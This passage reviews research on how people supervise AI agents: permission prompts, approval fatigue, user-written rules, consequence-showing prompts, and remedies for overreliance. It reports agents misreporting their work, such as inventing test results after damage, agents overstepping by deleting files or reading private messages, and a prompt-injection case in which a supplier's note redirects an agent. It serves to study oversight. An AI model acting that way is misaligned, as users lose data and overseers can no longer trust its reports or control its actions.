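To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic then ran the same commands through an automated check it offers as a replacement for the prompts. The figures in the table are calculated from the published totals.

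| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the commands and the check stopped 89 per cent. Adding human review to the check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943.

In the travel example, where the agent succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the user had to catch about 56 per cent of its errors to break even. If she caught them at the testers' rate, she would lose about $7.55 a booking, compared with $10 if she never checked. If she caught them at the automated check's rate, she would gain about $6. A wrong booking may be easier or harder to spot than a dangerous command.

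Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached that point may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

The testers also had little to lose because they worked in an environment built for the study. Someone protecting her own files might read more carefully. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and promotes the check as a way to leave the agent working for longer. False alarms also matter, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In an earlier test on employees' ordinary use, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions.

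In that earlier test, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which an agent had actually overstepped its instructions. Anthropic conceded that for people who review every action carefully, switching to the check was "arguably a regression". The later experiment suggests that such careful reviewers are rare, at least among paid testers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

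### How supervision changes with experience

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

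Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making them safer.

Part of the rise in interruptions would be expected even if users were no more vigilant, because a user who approves every step can stop the agent at the next prompt, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Not every interruption is an act of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), but 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

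The growth in auto-approval has other possible explanations too. Claude Code's default settings required new users to approve each action, so some of the growth may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. The most experienced users were also unusually enthusiastic, averaging about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the roughly five months the data could cover, and they may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

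Anthropic's own staff may have learned to match their supervision to the agent's reliability. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less often makes sense if the agent has become more reliable. But Claude, the model behind the agent, judged which sessions had succeeded, and the developer's employees may not be typical users.

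Most individual actions also carry little risk. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. A user could therefore safely skip most prompts if she knew which ones. But if irreversible actions are spread evenly, an agent that takes 100 actions at that rate would more likely than not take at least one that can't be undone.

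### Overtrust, fatigue or learned calibration

A user who approves everything may believe the agent is more reliable than it is, may be too tired to read, or may have learned correctly that nearly all its requests are safe. Overtrusting users need better information about the agent's errors and tired users need fewer prompts, while users who judge the risk correctly may need no help. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask users how often they expect a harmful request and compare the answers with the true rate. Anthropic did not do this in either study.

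Programmers' accounts contain signs of all three. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that eventually "I stopped caring". Another described almost abandoning review when work was due in three hours, and only testing the result before delivering it.

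These accounts suggest fatigue and time pressure, but trust also played a part. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and 31.8 per cent watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. That could be sensible learning or overtrust, depending on how reliable the agent really was.

The best evidence for calibration is that people said they were selective, which is the specificity that Lee and See wanted. Three-quarters (76.6 per cent) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 61.7 per cent would never give it access to sensitive data.

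However, people may overstate how much attention they pay. Seventy per cent of survey respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86 per cent of planted dangers. But the two groups were different, and the survey's volunteers may have cared more about the subject than most people. Respondents could also be selective about the kinds of action they allow and still miss a dangerous action of a familiar kind.

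Inattention can even be reasonable. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading each one properly takes ten seconds. Reading all 1,000 takes nearly three hours, which costs about $83 if the user values her time at $30 an hour. That is worth spending to protect the only copy of her family photographs, but not to protect a file she has backed up. A user who knows the odds and the stakes can therefore ignore prompts without overtrusting the agent. But most users know neither, and an agent that overstates its confidence, like the one in Arghal and colleagues' game, would make the odds harder to learn.

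### Which actions people want to approve

Students who were new to agents also distinguished between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science undergraduates each used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
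| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The AI agent OpenClaw sent an email without showing a preview, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. One of them had told the agent to send the message and still expected it to pause first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which a user objects to an action she had not authorised, even if the agent did it well.

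They suggest that the students cared less about the stakes than about whether an action was irreversible and visible to others. An error in the assignment check could have harmed a student more than a clumsy email, but in that task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the tasks differed in several ways at once. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from the quality of the message.

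People who want the agent to ask may still not read its questions. The students rated a single email in a 45-minute session, and nobody tested whether they would still check the fiftieth. Their answers support asking less often, and mainly about actions such as sending, which would leave more attention for the remaining prompts.

### Reports of damaged files

Public reports show some of what happens when supervision fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compiles 290 reports of coding agents misusing access to files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. In one case, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" erased the user's entire home folder, because the computer reads that symbol as the folder's address.

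The researchers judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the prompt told the user too little to make an informed decision. Some reports fell into both groups.

Even a careful reader can make a mistake when an approval prompt is uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but the file may contain any instructions. Someone who approves it can't see what she is agreeing to, even if she isn't tired and has no inflated belief about the agent.

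The reports don't show that turning off approval prompts makes harm more likely. About 28 per cent of them involved auto-approval, while in Anthropic's usage data 20 to 40 per cent of sessions used full auto-approval, depending on the user's experience. The figures cover different products and periods, but there is no obvious sign that people who auto-approve are over-represented in the reports. Public reports are also a poor sample, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small mistake they fixed quickly.

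These cases do show how bad the consequences can be. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40 per cent of cases involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. Where the agent's response was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11 per cent. A user who waits for the agent to report a problem may therefore never hear about it.

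Users were not mainly to blame. Model errors contributed to 168 reports and limits of the surrounding software to 218, with many reports counted under more than one cause. Agents sometimes ignored even explicit written instructions or lost track of them in long sessions.

### Rules written in advance

If people tire of answering prompts, they might do better to decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of errands, including email and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

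One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the prompt appeared |
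|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote rules were the least protected. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

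The main reason was that participants seldom used the rules to settle decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. No task required private information, so a "never" rule on it would not have interfered with any of them. Yet only ten of the 35 participants chose one, and the published counts imply that 36 of the 70 attempts to read private information in this group succeeded.

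It is less clear why they approved so much more at the prompts than the other groups did. Their "never" rules had already removed some actions, so the prompts they saw were not a random selection. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 60 per cent of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, counting those that never reached a prompt, compared with 40 per cent among people who reviewed every action individually. Setting some rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the dangers, but Yan did not ask them for their reasons.

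More than half the rule-writing group also joined after random assignment had ended, when the study was recruiting only for that group. The result doesn't seem to depend on these later participants, since the gap between rule-writing and individual approval was slightly larger, at 25 points, among people recruited earlier. However, only 16 of those earlier participants had written rules.

Participants may have wanted some of what Yan counts as failure. Nearly everyone in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which was not part of the task but which a traveller might welcome. Buying unrequested insurance is a mistake only if the user doesn't want it, and nobody in the simulation spent real money. The public post announcing that the user was travelling is harder to explain this way. People who wrote rules approved it 48 per cent of the time when asked, compared with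 21 per cent for people who were asked to approve every action.

The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40 per cent, but once Yan included the time people spent writing the rules, any time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. People who wrote rules felt no less in control than the others, so a company that relied on user ratings would not have noticed that the rule-writers were less protected.

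Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person. But Salerno and colleagues point out that a person may repeatedly approve the same request because she is tired or in a hurry. A rule learned from those approvals would keep allowing requests she hadn't considered carefully. Yan's version would ask her to confirm the rule first, but she may approve that prompt just as inattentively.

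### Prompts that show consequences

A better permission prompt might help users who are willing to read it but can't see what an action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

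The researchers designed a prompt that repeats the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and explains in a sentence where the contents came from. They compared it with three other prompts, showing each prompt to 20 volunteers. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
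|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the new prompt reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

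The new prompt did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and propose a diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

People also became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests, which could outweigh the benefit where harmful requests are rare. If ten of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, the new prompt would stop about three more harmful actions than the short description would. Users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and, judging by the median times, spend nearly five more hours deciding. The new prompt may therefore be worth using for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

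Real users might not behave that way for long. Half the requests in the study were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and a session took only about 20 minutes. The advantage might shrink after a month in which nearly every request was safe. Neither this prompt nor Yan's rules used cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The experiments therefore did not test whether cognitive forcing would keep users alert.

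The prompt also moves the user's trust from the agent to the software that writes the summary. The summaries in the experiment were correct, but when the researchers tested the software separately, it identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A user who has learned to rely on the summaries might approve a harmful action because its summary contains no warning. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice an incorrect summary.

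### Reviewing changes after the agent has acted

Another approach is to let the agent work and make its changes easy to reverse. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can also see what each command changed and return to an earlier state. The system still needs the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because reading can't be undone.

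In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents detected and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in a temporary area where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less often.

This replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and a tired user could accept the final list of changes as carelessly as she accepted the prompts. But the list shows her what happened to her files, which is often hard to tell from a command, and she can read it when the work is finished instead of being interrupted throughout.

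The method covers files but not the emails, purchases and public posts that consumer agents such as Dots also handle. For some of these, a delay could provide part of the same protection. Yan proposes a short countdown before an action runs, so that the user can cancel it. A user who is happy with the action doesn't have to do anything, but the countdown protects her only if she is watching, and people often use an agent so that they can do something else.

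## Which warnings and interface changes recalibrate trust

Warnings can reduce how much bad AI advice people follow simply by making them follow less advice of every kind, just as permission prompts can make people refuse legitimate requests. A warning or interface change recalibrates trust only if it makes people reject more wrong answers without also making them reject as many right ones. Researchers have found several ways to lower reliance on AI, but few that clearly do this.

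### How a warning can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Users can follow an answer or work the question out alone, and when they work alone they are right 40 per cent of the time. The company that runs the AI then adds a warning.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Questions worked out alone | Of those, right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
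| Before the warning | 63 | 24 | 13 | 5.2 | 68.2 |
| After the warning | 49 | 15 | 36 | 14.4 | 63.4 |

The warning reduces overreliance by more than a third, yet users end up with fewer right answers. They reject nine more of the AI's wrong answers, but also 14 more of its right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer gains them 0.4 of a point on average, while rejecting a right one loses them 0.6, so they would have to reject at least three more wrong answers for every two more right ones to avoid a net loss.

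This loss is easy to miss in the percentages. The share of wrong answers that users follow falls by 30 points, from 80 to 50 per cent, while the share of right answers they follow falls by only 20 points, from 90 to 70 per cent. Users have become more selective, but they lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones, because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. The same change in behaviour would leave the score unchanged if the AI were right half the time, but would lower it by 10.8 points if the AI were right 95 per cent of the time. A warning that suited an early chatbot could therefore do harm when attached to a more accurate one.

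Lower accuracy can still be worth accepting if the AI's errors do more harm than the user's own. In this example, the warning would be justified if a wrong answer from the AI did at least one and a half times as much damage as a mistake the user made alone.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in a randomised experiment with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made half the advice right and half wrong.

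One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third saw the advice with words highlighted if the model had given them a low probability. The fourth read the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the recommendation.

The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The last column applies those rates to the example above, in which the AI is right 70 times out of 100.

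| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 61.0 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64.5 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 57.3 |
| With the answer hidden | 58% | 37% | 59.9 |

Only the disclaimer made people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Highlighting and hiding the answer each reduced reliance on both kinds of advice, although either drop in following right advice could be due to chance. If the AI in the example were right only half the time, as it was in the experiment, hiding the answer would raise the score slightly, from 48.6 to 50.

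Bo and colleagues judged the remedies by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer. But a higher ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the first example, the ratio rises from about 1.13 to 1.4 while the score falls.

The evidence for the disclaimer is also thin. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for each of three remedies, once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, using a different definition of reliance each time. Of these 12 comparisons, only the disclaimer's effect on the logic questions was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.04). If no remedy worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The groups' final accuracy on the logic questions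 did not differ significantly. The review by Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects.

No remedy improved the ratio in the jar task. Participants who had to do the last step of the calculation themselves often ignored the advice. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent when it was helpful and from 85 to 57 per cent when it was unhelpful.

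Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than when they chose correctly. Among people who followed wrong advice, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence than those who didn't.

### Expressions of doubt

A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Highlighting is meant to help with this, but it is based on the probability of each word, which is different from the probability that a statement is true. A model might assign a high probability to a fact but split the probability of the next word between "large" and "big", so the interface would highlight a harmless choice of words. Bo and colleagues didn't tell participants how they had calculated the highlighting, and suspect that participants found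 it confusing.

Plain expressions of doubt may be easier to use. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to follow wrong answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". The effect depended on the phrasing. Analysis by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that matching the wording to a model's internal confidence would also help users tell right answers from wrong ones. However, a model that is confident in a wrong answer would leave out the expression of doubt when users needed it.

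Users also respond to features of a conversation other than stated confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rel-A.I* that people's reliance on a language model changed with the topic and with greetings that conveyed warmth or competence, such as "I'm happy to help!" A company could therefore match a chatbot's expressions of doubt to its accuracy and still encourage overreliance through the chatbot's friendly manner.

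### Explanations and sources

People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that an AI is competent, instead of using the explanation to find flaws in the AI's reasoning as designers have often hoped. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, for example, gave more credence to longer explanations. An explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between whether an explanation seems sensible to people, whether it helps them do something, and whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A clear and persuasive explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning could give users unjustified confidence.

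Explanations are most useful when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people decide whether to think about an AI's advice by weighing the effort against the benefits. It reports five studies with 731 participants in total. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

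Suppose an AI adds up 40 invoices, and its user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the total is wrong. If catching an error is worth $5 to her, a check that would catch it is worth up to 50 cents, or one minute of her time at $30 an hour. A note that the AI left out one invoice as a duplicate might help, because she can look at that invoice in a few seconds, whereas a description of how the AI did the addition would still leave her to add up the invoices herself.

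Overtrust makes such checks less likely, so even a good explanation may go unread. If the user puts the chance of an error at 1 per cent, she will think the check is worth only six seconds of her time, whatever the true error rate is.

Links to sources can make factual answers easier to check. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues that Welzel and Vincent describe, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a remedy for miscalibrated trust should do. This benefit depends on people opening the links, though, and language models sometimes invent references. Users who treat a link as proof without checking it would be no better protected than users who are impressed by a long explanation.

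The form of an explanation may also affect how much people think about it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which people judged statements better when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it gave the reason directly. In another study they cite, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. The second result is another reason to doubt that making people work harder always makes them more careful.

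### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 people on the crowd-working site Mechanical Turk. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

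In the first version, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the second, they made their own choice before seeing it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. The researchers compared these designs with two that immediately showed the suggestion and an explanation, one of which also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient to remove.

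| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. It also barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. This loss of about five points on three-quarters of the questions almost cancelled out the gain of 19 points on the quarter the AI got wrong. With a more accurate AI, the same gain and loss would have lowered the overall score.

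The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to make people answer first or to make them wait. Showing the AI's confidence did not work noticeably better than the explanation alone.

Buçinca and colleagues also found signs that forcing helps people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who identified both the ingredient to remove and its replacement correctly from 2 to 11 per cent. Among people low in the trait, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier part of the task, identifying the ingredient to remove.

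Later results have been less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Vejandla and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing on 373 people who used a biased AI to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. None of the three reduced the AI's influence on biased decisions, and the failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. Thinking longer may not help much if people have no way to tell that the advice is wrong.

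Changing what the AI provides may be more effective in such cases. The 2022 paper *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Participants followed a biased AI's recommendations, but they kept to their own unbiased decisions when the AI attached a descriptive flag to the case instead of recommending an action. Such flags would presumably also help less when the AI is right and the person is wrong.

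In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the remedies that improved appropriate reliance, and displays of uncertainty and some common types of explanation among those that had no effect. Seven of the studies reported improvements, five reported that reliance became less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. But the studies used different measures, and a study that counts only how often people follow wrong advice can report an improvement even if accuracy doesn't rise.

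### Warnings during a conversation

Forcing may be especially awkward in a chat because users would have to stop many times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers scripted ten of its 28 replies to be manipulative, for example by flattering the user or praising an expensive, lower-rated hotel. A separate program monitored the conversations for manipulation. The table shows how often participants followed the manipulative recommendations.

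| Protection | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced the share of people who chose the worse hotel, from 50 per cent with no protection to 13 per cent. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that requiring one helped.

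Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the ten messages. Those who saw the dismissable warning went along with less of the manipulation but did not report noticing more of it afterwards. Either people can resist a tactic without recognising it, or these participants noticed it and didn't bother to flag it.

It is unclear whether the warning recalibrated trust. The main measure covered only manipulative recommendations, so it can't show whether people also became less willing to accept harmless ones. They had some reason to be, because the program made mistakes. In the group with the dismissable warning, about four of the about 13 alerts per person came after replies that the researchers had meant to be neutral.

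### AI that sometimes declines to answer

If users can't tell which answers are wrong, a developer can try to make the AI withhold the wrong ones. In the first example, suppose the AI declines to answer 15 of the 30 questions it would have got wrong, and also five that it would have got right. Users answer those 20 questions themselves and treat the remaining answers as they did before the warning. Their score rises from 68.2 to 70.3, even though they are no better at judging the AI.

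This gain could disappear if users react badly when the AI withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings, with advice written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial, but the researchers withheld advice on two decisions they had chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

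The result depended on how people rated their own financial expertise. Among the 115 with the highest self-ratings, 53.3 per cent switched if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38.2 per cent if it had always given advice. Among the rest, the figures were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People's accuracy on the questions did not predict how they responded.

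Withholding advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in it. At first, the two groups accepted advice about equally often when their first answer was wrong. Later in the session, acceptance was 67 per cent among those who had gone through periods without advice and 41 per cent among those who had received it constantly. The group with gaps in advice also reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues think this explains the effect, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, far less than the 15-point difference between the groups.

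All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The same people might also have accepted more wrong advice if the AI had given any. Because the gaps in the advice were random, the effect did not depend on the AI withholding advice where it was likely to be wrong. A company could produce the same effect by making a poor AI decline a few questions and describing this as good judgement.

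### Feedback on accuracy

Showing people how often an AI has been right is the most direct way to correct an inflated belief, but it can discourage them from using a system that outperforms them. This happened in the admissions experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis also list a poor first impression of an AI among the factors that make reliance less appropriate.

An average figure may also be too general to improve anyone's decisions. Suppose the AI in the example gets 58 of 60 questions about tax rates right, but only 12 of 40 about tax reliefs, and that a user working alone would be right 40 per cent of the time on either topic. If she knows only that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, she should follow every answer, and she scores 70. If she knows its accuracy on each topic, she should follow it on rates and work out the questions about reliefs herself, which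 raises her expected score to 74. Such feedback gives her trust the specificity that Lee and See recommended.

Only someone who knows the right answers can give such feedback. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and that financial advisers may wait years to see how an investment turns out. Developers could instead publish accuracy figures for different kinds of question, but they would need to update them with each new model.

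### Training people to use AI

The evidence on AI literacy training is less direct. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which checklists, pauses and similar steps at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about common thinking errors. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Knowing about a type of error is evidently not enough to make people look for it at the right time.

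Information about an AI can also reduce reliance without helping people judge its output. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with AI suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on topics such as trust and religion. On average, seeing the chart reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by 20 per cent.

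Lower reliance may be a good result if the aim is more personal writing, which was the researchers' concern. But most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart gave participants little reason to reject them. The study didn't sort suggestions into good and bad, so its result is evidence of lower reliance, not better judgement.

### Whether the effects last

These experiments were too short to show whether any remedy keeps working. The median participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished in less than ten minutes. The sessions run by Buçinca and colleagues and by Wolczynski and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, and those run by Poonsiriwong and colleagues lasted 30 to 40. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

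Warnings are likely to lose their effect with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to computer-security warnings the more often they saw them, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade in the same way and suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users. Timing also matters. In another study of security messages, people were much less likely to disregard a warning that appeared at a natural break than one that interrupted a task.

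The experiments also used AI that is now out of date. Buçinca and colleagues simulated theirs, Bo and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did Poonsiriwong and colleagues, and Wolczynski and colleagues used recorded advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5. People may respond to a disclaimer in much the same way whichever model gives the advice. The disclaimer's effect on their accuracy will still change, because a remedy that makes people reject advice indiscriminately makes them reject more correct advice as the advice improves.

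### What users dislike

Users tend to dislike remedies that get in their way. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three remedies than without one. Those who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and said it made them less confident. Hiding the answer made people take much longer, while the disclaimer added very little time.

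Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered cognitive forcing more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately. Differences in trust and willingness to use the system were often small enough to be due to chance. Across all the designs, however, people who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

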